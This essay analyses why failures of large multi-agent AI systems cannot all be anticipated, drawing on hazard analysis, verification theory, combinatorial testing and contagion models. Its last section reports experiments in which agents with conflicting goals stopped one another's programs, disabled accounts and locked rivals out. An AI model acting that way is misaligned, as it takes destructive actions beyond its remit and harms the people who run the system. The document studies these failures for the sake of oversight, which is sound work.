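# Why designers cannot anticipate every failure of a large agent system, and what this means for oversight

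## What is a large agent system, and what counts as anticipating its failures?

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and a firm that has one agent can easily add many more. The agents then pass work to one another, read one another's notes and use the same accounts and files.

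This causes trouble for the people responsible for them. The usual way to make a machine safe is to ask beforehand how it could go wrong and prepare for each possibility. The objection is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a large group of agents could go wrong. This objection covers several claims, including one that is close to trivial and another that is alarming, and evidence for the trivial one gives very little support to the alarming one.

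### The terms, and an invented firm

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an agent as software that works in a loop. It plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and repeats these steps. A model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent under this definition. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as saving a file or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. Reid and colleagues use "plan" to mean only that the program produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person.

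A large agent system consists of many agents that act at the same time and affect one another through messages, shared files or shared resources. Reid and colleagues include systems with as few as two agents and give no number for "large", and there is probably no good one. A more practical test comes from their list of risk factors, which includes agents acting faster, and at greater scale, than human reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise. By that test, a dozen fast agents may count as a large system, while two hundred agents that each send one message a day may not. Many large systems include a shared store, which is a memory, library or message board that several agents read from and write to.

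In an invented example, a firm hands its supplier invoices to 100 agents. Some read the invoices as they arrive, some match them against orders and deliveries, some email suppliers about discrepancies, and some make the payments. They all keep notes in a shared store, so what one agent records about a supplier, such as that it sends duplicates every December or has changed banks, is available to the other 99. The firm owns every agent and can inspect or switch off any of them, which is the most favourable arrangement Reid and colleagues consider. Even so, the suppliers' emails come from outside the firm, and a supplier's own agent may have written them.

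A failure mode is a distinct way a system can do something its designers did not want. One example is an agent reading 1,500 as 15,000. Other failure modes arise only from interactions between agents, even when each agent passes its own tests. Tiberio Caetano, one of Reid's co-authors, told the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources that "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

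A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, whatever caused it. Thomas (2013), in slides teaching an engineering method of hazard analysis, defines it as a state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when the surroundings are at their worst. In the invoice firm, a payment order waiting in the queue with a stranger's account number on it is a hazard. A misread scan, a forged email or a wrong note in the store could have put the number there. The worst surroundings would be a bank that pays at once and a stranger who empties the account by evening. An analyst can describe this hazard without knowing any of the ways it could arise.

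Oversight here means the ways people limit, watch, correct and stop a system, including limits they set before it runs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the roles people play in running AI systems, uses a narrower definition, reserving "overseer" for someone with the preparation and position to monitor operations consciously and step in. By that definition, a clerk who clicks "approve" 3,000 times a day is part of the payment process, not an overseer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems to be effective, so having a person present is not enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that came out of a research seminar, treats human oversight as one safety layer within broader risk management, because people who watch and intervene cannot deal with every risk.

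### Types and instances

Suppose an invoice agent misreads a scanned letter and writes in the shared store that a supplier has a new bank account. A second agent copies this into its summary of the supplier. A third finds the same account in both notes, accepts it as correct, and pays four invoices to a stranger.

The designers may well have listed "a false note spreads" as a risk before launch, but they could not have foreseen the particular letter, three agents and four payments involved on Tuesday. "A false note spreads" is a type of failure, and Tuesday's chain of events is an instance of it. Designers can foresee the type without foreseeing any of its instances, and this is not a fault, just as fire officers can plan for fires without knowing which waste bin will catch fire.

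It is harder to say how specific a type of failure must be before naming it counts as anticipating it. A reasonable test is whether a designer could have used the description to build a check that would have caught the particular failure. "Something goes wrong with a payment" covers Tuesday's events but is too vague to have helped anyone. "A false note spreads" arguably passes, since it suggests the obvious rule that no change of bank account takes effect until someone confirms it with a source outside the store.

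A real case shows how much a failure type can leave unspecified. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), an official summary of the study by Reid and colleagues, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent asked another to use a contact list that had never existed. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest of the group took the file as evidence that the list had existed and been corrupted, and they all tried to recover it. The agents carried on even though people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list.

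The type here is an old one: anyone who has worked in an office has seen a mistake harden into a fact. But a designer who foresaw the type, and who relied on a human to correct the error, would have had the right failure and the wrong safeguard. (This is a single case. It establishes that such a thing can happen and gives no idea how often.)

The same distinction helps with an apparent contradiction. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes that none of the failure modes in the study is entirely new, and that agents only make them faster, larger and harder to catch in time. Further down the same page, it writes that entirely new types of failure emerge when agents interact. Both can be true if the second statement sorts failures into more specific types than the first. The contact list failure is very old if it is described as "a group comes to share a false belief", but it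 is hard to find a precedent if it is described as "an agent makes an empty file to satisfy a request, and other agents take the file for proof". Anyone who claims that a failure was new or old should therefore state the level of description they are using.

### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

A failure is unforeseen if nobody predicted it, and unforeseeable if nobody could have. After an accident, people easily mistake the first for the second, although showing each one requires very different evidence.

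An investigator can determine whether a failure was unforeseen by checking the design documents, the test plans and the research published before it happened. If even one dated paragraph describes that type of failure, someone foresaw it. It also matters who did. The invoice firm's designers may have missed a failure that any researcher in the field could have told them about, in which case the remedy is for designers to read the existing research.

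It is much harder to establish that a failure was "unforeseeable", because what designers could have found depends on their resources. They could find almost any failure by running a perfect copy of the system for an unlimited time, but very few in an afternoon at a whiteboard. A sensible standard is what a competent team could have found with the knowledge, tools and budget available beforehand. Even by that standard, showing that a failure was unforeseeable would take either a proof that no available method could have found it, or serious attempts by independent teams who did not know the outcome and all missed it. Asking experts afterwards is nearly useless, since the path to the empty file looks obvious to anyone who already knows what happened.

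The pair of words also leaves out failures that designers considered and set aside. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US nuclear regulator, distinguishes known from unknown omissions in probabilistic risk assessments, the models engineers use to estimate how often a plant will have an accident. An omission is known when the analysts had no method for the problem, or judged its contribution negligible and spent their effort elsewhere. If the invoice firm's designers had discussed forged emails from suppliers and dismissed them as too rare to bother with, a later loss to a forged email would be a failure they foresaw and left out, and calling it unforeseen would wrongly excuse them.

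Drouin and colleagues do not, however, divide unknown omissions into those that a better search would have found and those that no search would have found. That is the distinction that matters to a firm deciding whether to pay for another month of listing failures.

Nearly every individual failure in a large agent system is unforeseeable, but this is harmless as long as the designers have anticipated that type of failure. A type that nobody could have foreseen would be much more serious.

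### Three strengths of the claim

Nuclear engineers had a version of this argument half a century ago. In 1975 a large American study tried to calculate the risk of reactor accidents using event trees, which follow an initial fault through the safeguards that might work or fail, and fault trees, which trace a failed system back to its possible causes. The regulator then appointed a group to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that completeness in the mathematical sense is "conceptually impossible". They cared more about whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They called an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

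That reply separates three claims that people often run together.

The weakest claim is that any list of failures will be incomplete. A single failure of a type not on a list shows that the list is incomplete, but showing this for every list takes a general argument, because any number of incomplete lists doesn't prove that the next one must be incomplete. The claim also has to be about lists that are specific enough to use, since anyone can complete a list by adding "anything else". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses three broad headings, miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which cover many failures but are not specific enough for a designer to know what to check.

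A longer list of failures also doesn't prove that the earlier list was incomplete. An earlier Australian study, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), identified six key failure modes, and Reid and colleagues discuss more a year later. But the later study includes agents from different organisations and on the open internet, so its wider scope explains part of the increase. Reid and colleagues also describe their selection as "selective rather than exhaustive".

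A stronger claim is that nobody can tell how incomplete a list is. This does not follow from the weak one, because there are ways to estimate what is missing. Suppose that two teams study the invoice system separately. Each lists 40 failure modes, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found three quarters of what the first team found, so perhaps its 40 are three quarters of everything there is. That makes about 53 in total. The teams have 50 between them, which leaves about three missing. (Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way.)

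The method's main weakness is its assumption that the teams overlook failures independently. If both teams learned from the same catalogue, or asked the same language model for ideas, they will find and miss the same failures. The greater overlap then lowers the estimate of how many failures are missing, when it should rise. The strong claim would gain support if later failures showed a series of these estimates to be badly wrong, and lose support if the estimates held up.

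The nuclear reviewers also disagreed about what operating experience showed. Some noted that several hundred reactor-years had passed, long enough that early signs of major unlisted accidents might have begun to show, and that nobody had recognised any, with the possible exception of an incident at the Browns Ferry plant. They concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the estimated risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up", and one member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever give such confidence for a machine that complex. The first group's argument seems reasonable for reactors that stay much the same for years. It applies poorly to a firm that replaces the model behind its 100 agents every few months, because much of the track record then comes from a different system.

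The strongest claim is that some of the missing failures will be grave. This needs evidence about their size as well as their number, because the missing failures could all be trivial. The factor of two used by Lewis and colleagues can serve as a measure of size. If the failures on the invoice firm's list cost it £50,000 in an average year, then an unlisted failure that costs £1 million once in twenty years adds an average of £50,000 a year, which doubles the total. An unlisted failure that costs £200 a month does not matter much.

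To support the strongest claim, that unanticipated failures will be grave, someone would have to take careful lists of failures written in advance and compare the harm from failures missing from those lists with the harm from failures on them. Public incidents are a biased sample because small surprises rarely make the news. The harm also depends on what the agents can reach. A false note does almost no harm in a system that only drafts payments, but the same note could do a great deal in one that sends them. The strongest claim is therefore hard to defend as a general prediction. It is easier to defend the claim that nobody can rule out some of these failures being grave, which is enough for most decisions about oversight.

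### Why oversight depends on the answer

Much oversight works from a list of known failures. For each one, the designers write a test to run before launch and an alarm or a rule to apply afterwards. Drouin and colleagues describe a way to extend this approach to known gaps, which is to show that even the worst credible outcome of what was left out would barely change the result. The invoice firm could do this for forged emails, but not for a failure that nobody has thought of, because it would have no worst case to examine. For unknown gaps, Drouin and colleagues turn to other methods, such as safety margins.

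So the firm's next step depends on which claim is true. If its list of failures is merely incomplete, the firm can add to it after each surprise and expect surprises to become rarer. If nobody can tell how incomplete the list is, clean test results show how the agents handle the known failures but can't be used to estimate the risk of others. If the firm cannot rule out grave failures among the missing ones, it needs some protection that works without identifying the cause. For example, a daily limit on the agents' payments, enforced by the bank, would cap that day's loss at the same sum whether the cause was a misread letter, a forged email or something nobody had anticipated.

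## Can the possible failures be listed one by one?

A large agent system has too many possible states for designers to check each one for failures. Suppose that each of the invoice firm's 100 agents can be in any of 10 conditions, such as idle, waiting for a supplier's reply, or working from an out-of-date note. The system then has 10^100 joint states. A computer that had checked a billion of them a second since the Big Bang would by now have checked only about 4 × 10^26.

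Looking at small groups of agents helps a little. The 100 agents form 4,950 pairs with 100 joint conditions each, or 495,000 situations. They also form 161,700 triples, with about 162 million situations in total. Timing adds more possibilities, because if 10 agents each write one note to the shared store, the notes can arrive in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million. The order can matter a great deal. For example, an agent pays the wrong person if it reads the store after a false bank account arrives but before the correction does.

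However, these are all counts of individual instances, which designers don't need to foresee. The counts also don't rule out a method that could check all the states without visiting each one.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Three results from theoretical computer science limit how clever such a method can be. Each of them is narrower than it first looks.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the oldest of these results. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it.

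No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a payment. If one could, it could also tell whether any given program finishes. Someone could block the program's own payments, add a final line that sends one, and run the checker on the altered program, which sends a payment if and only if the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for every possible program.

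Rice's theorem rules out only a method that always gives the correct answer for all programs. It still allows a proof that one particular program never sends a payment, or a checker that is always right when it answers but sometimes returns "unknown". The theorem does not depend on the number of agents, since it already applies to a program running alone. It also assumes unlimited memory. As Esparza (2014) points out in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, a fixed number of components with finitely many states each can reach only finitely many configurations, so an exhaustive search would answer most questions about them, given enough time.

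Some systems can have any number of components. As summarised in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder, 2024), Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that no general procedure can verify such a system for every possible number of components, even if each component is a simple machine with finitely many states.

Esparza sketches a short proof. Simple agents are arranged in a row, and each communicates only with its neighbours. Each agent stores one square of the tape that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes. A row of N agents can then carry out any computation that fits on N squares. A row of some length reaches a bad state exactly when the computation reaches its accepting state, and no procedure can decide in general whether that happens. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals*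 (2012) notes that the problem stays undecidable even for components of constant size that pass a single token around a ring. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues add, in their survey *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, that this result requires the token to carry a value that the components can change.

The invoice firm has 100 agents, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't touch it. It starts to matter when the firm wants a guarantee that will survive hiring agent number 101, or number 5,000. Even then there are ways out, because the proof depends on the components having identities and on who can talk to whom. Without identities, the answer depends on how the components communicate. Esparza surveys crowds of identical, finite-state components and asks whether any of them can ever reach an unsafe state, for any size of crowd:

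- If everyone must receive every message, a procedure exists, but its running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.
- With a shared store that components lock while they use it, the memory needed can grow exponentially.
- With a shared store that has no locks, and with some components given special roles at the start, the problem is NP-complete, which is the difficulty of many everyday scheduling puzzles.

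An unlocked store is easier to verify because one component may overwrite a message before any other reads it, so the components can't use the store for elaborate joint computation. Guillou and colleagues find that verification is also easier when no component can be ready to send and ready to receive in the same state. In general, the less agents can do with one another's messages, the easier the system is to check. A large agent system bought because its agents share what they know is therefore harder to check.

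(The number of agents isn't even a reliable guide to the difficulty. Guillou and colleagues describe a case, with components that have unbounded memory and share an unlocked register, in which verification is possible for an arbitrary number of components and becomes undecidable once the number is fixed.)

The remaining theorem is about planning. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) considers a designer who knows everything about a system: its possible states, the chances of moving between them, what each agent will see and what each outcome is worth. The designer wants to know whether any set of instructions would let the agents earn at least a given total value within a fixed number of steps. Each agent's instructions can depend only on what that agent has observed.

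If a single agent sees everything, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the situation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two agents that see different parts, the problem becomes NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time method can solve it, and any method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

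The proof helps show why two agents make the problem so much harder than one does. It starts from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete, deciding whether tiles of certain types can fill an enormous board so that neighbours always match. In the two-agent version, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile without knowing which square the other saw, and the pair loses a point if the answers couldn't belong to one correct tiling. They can be certain of never losing a point only if their instructions contain the same correct tiling of the entire board.

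So nobody should expect an efficient method that finds the best joint plan for every group of agents. But a firm can accept a decent plan, and its own problem may be far easier than the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of the problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. The theorem also doesn't count failures. Agents may do no harm while following a mediocre plan, or occasionally pay a stranger while following the best one available.

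A shared store may not make the planning easier. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the agents' lack of a common belief about the state, and observes that a channel that makes every observation public turns the problem back into the one-agent version. Goldman and Zilberstein, however, found that adding communication left the worst case unchanged in every class they studied. Both findings can probably hold if the channel has to be complete, and a store of selected notes is not. A channel that makes planning easier can also make checking harder, because Esparza ranks messages that reach everyone as the hardest kind to verify.

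### Many states, few faults

However, a vast number of states can contain only a few kinds of failure. Suppose one invoice agent crashes in one of its 10 conditions. A tenth of the joint states, or 10^99, then contain the crash, but a designer can describe them all in one line and fix them with one repair.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) collected evidence on whether real software is like this. Kuhn works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Wallace and Gallo worked at NASA. For each failure, the three researchers counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger it. If a microwave oven fails only with the power on "High" and the timer at 20 minutes, the number is two. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives a real example, a failure that happened only when the altitude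 adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute.

Most of the failures studied took only a few conditions to trigger. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Only three of those involved more than two conditions, and none involved more than four. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered over 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large distributed system at NASA and found the same general pattern. They were surprised that failures in finished products were no harder to trigger than those in software still under development. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work covering thousands of failure reports has still found that six or fewer conditions trigger all, or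 nearly all, failures.

If this holds, testers can skip most of the combinations. They use a covering array, which is a table of tests arranged so that every combination of values for any two factors (or three, or four) appears in at least one row. With three yes-or-no factors there are eight possible invoices, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | New supplier | Foreign currency | Duplicate invoice |
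|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. The reduction in tests grows quickly as the system gets larger, because each test covers many combinations. For a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each, and so 10^20 possible settings, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four inputs. The number of tests rises only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. At that rate, the invoice firm could cover every four-way combination of its agents' conditions with roughly 30,000 tests instead of 10^100.

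That is an impressive reduction, and it greatly weakens the counting argument. The evidence should be treated with some caution, however. Engineers struggle to reproduce failures that need a dozen conditions, so such failures may never be recorded in enough detail to analyse, and two thirds of the medical recalls lacked that detail. On the other hand, Kuhn and colleagues counted conditions conservatively when reports were unclear, so some of the higher numbers may be too high. They also cite tests of an autonomous planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, which is closer to an AI agent than a browser is. Testing all pairs found over 80% of two classes of planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* also acknowledges that even six-way testing cannot guarantee finding every defect.

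### Proofs that avoid the list

Testing covers only a sample of a system's behaviour, while formal verification is an attempt to prove something about all of it, usually by having a computer explore a mathematical model of the system. This can work even when the model has a large number of states, because the computer can handle whole sets of states at once. *Parametric Verification* (2019) describes methods of this sort that verify models with more than 10^20 states.

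Symmetry also helps. If all 100 agents ran the same program and had no identities, only the number of agents in each condition would matter, and the number of distinct situations would fall from 10^100 to about 4 trillion. Some designs also have a cutoff, a size beyond which adding components brings no new kinds of violation. Bloem and colleagues report cutoffs of between two and five for rings that pass a token without a value. In another design, a component may move only when at least one other component is in a specified state. If each component has 10 states, checking groups of up to 12 components is enough to find every kind of violation that can occur at any size.

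Abstraction goes further by replacing a complicated system with a simpler one that keeps whatever matters for the property being checked. Clarke, Talupur and Veith (2006) use it to reduce systems with an unlimited number of processes to finite models that a computer can check.

The type of property being checked also matters. For components that broadcast to one another, Bloem and colleagues report that a computer can decide whether a safety property holds, but cannot in general do so for a liveness property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a payment going to an unconfirmed account. A liveness property requires that something good keeps happening, such as the agents processing invoices. An overseer worried about harm mostly needs to check safety properties.

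The invoice firm could make its proof even easier by putting a small piece of ordinary software between the agents and the bank. This gate would release a payment only if the account was on a confirmed list. Engineers could prove that the gate works for any sequence of requests, without modelling the agents or listing the reasons an agent might ask for a bad payment. The proof would cover only the property they chose, so the gate would still release payment for a forged invoice from a genuine supplier with a confirmed account.

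### Language, memory and change

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers can check a deterministic agent by examining every pairing of a state with an action, but that this method fails for agents built on generative models. Small changes in the input can produce large changes in behaviour, and an agent that works in a loop takes its own earlier text as input, which gives it repeated chances to drift. This is a position paper without experiments, so it gives reasons to expect trouble but does not measure how much.

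Covering arrays have the most difficulty with open-ended language, because testers must first name the features that matter. If only a few features of an email matter, Kuhn's findings already address the large number of possible emails. Testers normally divide a wide range of inputs into classes and assume that the software treats everything within a class alike. This is often reasonable for an invoice amount. With a supplier's letter, however, testers might vary the currency and the sender while the agent responds to an apologetic tone or to a phrase that resembles an instruction. A covering array combines only the factors on the testers' list, so it does not help them find a missing one.

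The public experiment with the non-existent contact list illustrates this. By a rough count, the failure needed four conditions: the request, the empty file, its misleading name and the other agents' trust in it. Four is within Kuhn's limit of six. A test that combined these conditions would probably have had a good chance of exposing the failure, but someone would first have had to list a misleading filename as a factor.

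Persistent memory makes the order of events a problem again. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and when agents share a memory, nearly all their behaviour does. A note written in March can cause a payment in June. Most notes concern unrelated suppliers, so the problem is smaller than the 3.6 million possible orders of 10 notes suggest. If only the relative order of two notes matters, two tests cover every pair, one with the notes in any order and one with that order reversed. These tests can miss failures that depend on three or more events, and nobody can assume that no such failures exist when agents summarise one another's summaries.

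Memory weakens the formal results too. The survey by Bloem and colleagues covers components with a fixed, finite set of states. Esparza shows that verification becomes undecidable again if each component has a simple counter, both for broadcasts and for a store with locks. Real agents run on finite computers, so the firm's system is finite and can be checked in principle. In practice, a text memory has far too many possible contents for any search to cover.

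Finally, the agents change, because the firm replaces the underlying model every few months and the notes in the store alter how the agents behave in between. The 30,000 tests describe the system as it was on the day they ran. The firm would have to repeat them after each replacement, with somebody or something judging every result. The figure of six may not apply to these agents either. It comes from counts of failures in conventional software, and Kuhn and colleagues call for studies of other classes of software before anyone extends it. The proof about the payment gate has neither problem, since it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the agents.

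### Which claim the mathematics supports

The counting argument proves the uncontroversial point that nobody can list every instance of failure. The types of failure may still be few enough to list, as evidence from ordinary software suggests.

A list of failure modes is complete if the system never does anything unwanted except in the listed ways. This is a property of the system's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no general procedure can confirm it for every program. A particular list for a particular system might still be complete, and if the system is simple enough, somebody might prove it. For 100 agents that read free text and remember what they read, no available method comes close to such a proof. The designers should therefore treat their list as incomplete, even though the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

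The theorems only partly support the claim that nobody can tell how incomplete a list is. They rule out a universal method that gives certainty, but not estimates based on comparing independent lists or on the statistics of test runs. They neither support nor refute the claim that some of the missing failures will be grave, because none of them includes a term for the amount of harm.

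## Why do agents that work well alone fail together?

In an interaction failure, agents that each pass their own tests fail when they work together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), an analysis of where autonomous systems need human judgement, describes the same pattern in automatic controllers, which can together cause an accident even though each works as designed.

Researchers have described several mechanisms behind these failures. The mechanisms often occur together, but it helps to consider them separately because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

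### How a false note spreads

The spread of the false note about a supplier's bank account depends largely on the branching number, the average number of further agents that adopt the note because one agent did. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections, and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines a version for unsupported claims that pass between agents.

If the branching number is 0.8, the first agent causes 0.8 further adoptions on average, those cause 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is:

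1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If the branching number is 1.5, the terms are 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on. They keep growing, so the note can spread until every agent has adopted it. Just below 1, small changes have a large effect. Raising the branching number from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected total from 10 to 20.

This helps explain why good individual test scores offer so little protection. Suppose an agent adopts one in every 50 false notes it reads, which most designers would consider a good result. If 40 other agents read each note, the branching number is 40/50, or 0.8. If the firm then lets 75 agents read each note, the number rises to 1.5, even though each agent is no more likely than before to adopt a false note.

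These are averages, and individual notes vary widely. Under the usual simplifying assumption that further adoptions follow a Poisson distribution, a note with a branching number of 1.5 still dies out early about four times in ten. So a firm that plants one false note as a test and sees it disappear has learned very little about whether other false notes would spread.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, add the possibility of correction. In their model, agents exchange messages in rounds. A message containing a false claim has a probability β of leading its reader to adopt the claim, and an agent that holds the claim drops it in any given round with probability δ. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if it states the claim or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim in order to reject it. The claim will grow at first if:

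β × ρ > δ

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the communication network, which measures how strongly the network can amplify a signal. When every agent reads every other agent's messages, ρ is one less than the number of agents, so it is 99 for the invoice firm. Even if each message persuaded its reader only 1% of the time, a false claim would grow unless agents dropped it at least 99% of the time in each round.

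The agents that Xie and colleagues studied came nowhere near that. Across four communication structures, the fitted drop rates were between 0 and 2.5% per round, and between 82% and 100% of the agents ended up with the false claims. The drop rate combines forgetting, self-correction and outside checks into a single figure, so we can't tell from it which of these was missing. But it suggests that designers shouldn't count on agents to correct one another's errors.

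A shared store probably makes correction harder still. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reviews earlier experiments indicating that false information can keep influencing agents after its original source is gone. In the invoice firm, deleting the first note would not change any of the summaries that other agents had made from it.

Errors can also build up without any single large mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and was tested after each rewrite on whether it could still answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which a reviewer of any one rewrite might easily accept. Newer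 models would probably lose less per rewrite, but even a small loss compounds over a long chain.

### The same mistake, many times

Agents can also go wrong together without exchanging a word. Suppose the invoice firm has three agents read each letter and acts only if they agree. If each agent misreads 1% of letters, and their errors are independent, all three will misread the same letter about once in a million. If they run on the same model and struggle with the same letters, the figure could be close to one in a hundred. The firm would have gained almost nothing from the extra readers, and their agreement would make the error look like a confirmed fact. (Agents that monitor other agents can share errors in the same way.)

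Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike such agents can be. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked 30 agents to build a computer game together, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code (a separate line of work) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could have discussed their plans, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

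Agents that make identical decisions about a scarce resource can bring a system to a halt, a more serious problem than a duplicated branch name. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An agent with the queue to itself could probably have sent requests this often without causing harm.

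These experiments come close to the worst case for similarity, since the 30 game-building agents ran on the same model and started at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because their histories and makers will differ, though it still expects them to behave more alike than people would. But a firm that buys one model and copies it 100 times would have a system fairly similar to Anthropic's. The 2.4 million requests come from a single run, so they don't show how often a queue would collapse.

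Using models from several makers may help less than it seems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that different models often share training data, design and training methods, and so may share blind spots.

Differences between agents can cause failures too. In a simulated driving test for *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, agents without special training failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 2 of 40 runs. The researchers then trained one model to pull over to the right, following American convention, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian convention. Together, these two models failed in 31 of 40 runs. So designers need agents to be alike when their actions must match, even though an agent meant to catch another's errors needs to differ from it.

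### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, an agent's actions change how other agents behave, and their responses come back to it as new input. In the invoice firm, the agent that recorded the wrong bank account might later read another agent's summary of that record and take it as confirmation that the account was correct.

Agreement can also reinforce itself. Reid and colleagues describe how each agent that accepts an error adds to the pressure on those that haven't, so a group can reach a firm consensus on something none of its members was confident about at first. In Xie and colleagues' model of decentralised groups, an agent that held a false claim had about a 37% chance per round of passing it to a given neighbour. If three such neighbours each persuade independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. The chance could be higher if the agent also treats their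 agreement as evidence.

Anthropic tested a related problem with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that showed the other to be better were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. When four agents had to pool the same facts, groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, over 400 discussions per model. They would have done better by tossing a coin. (Human groups have the same weakness, as Anthropic acknowledges.)

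Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter is a risky remedy, because the dissenter may be wrong or lying. In a separate test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. That seems right if trust is a single setting. However, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that models can get better at judging whom to believe.

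The flooded job queue may also have involved a feedback loop, since a crowded queue gives every agent a reason to ask more often. Automated trading has produced similar loops in real markets, as in the "flash crash" of 2010.

### Conflicting goals

Agents can also fail together because people give them incompatible instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to move a piece of server software from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew about the others at first. Each job was quite ordinary on its own. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

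Every model tested quickly treated the other agents' work as deliberate interference. The agents stopped one another's programs and disabled one another's accounts, more aggressively as time went on. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent locked the others out (force), all but one gave up (passivity), the agents reached a truce, or they reached no settlement.

The outcomes differed sharply by model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

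That is a large improvement, but greater capability alone doesn't seem to explain it. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out before accepting a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

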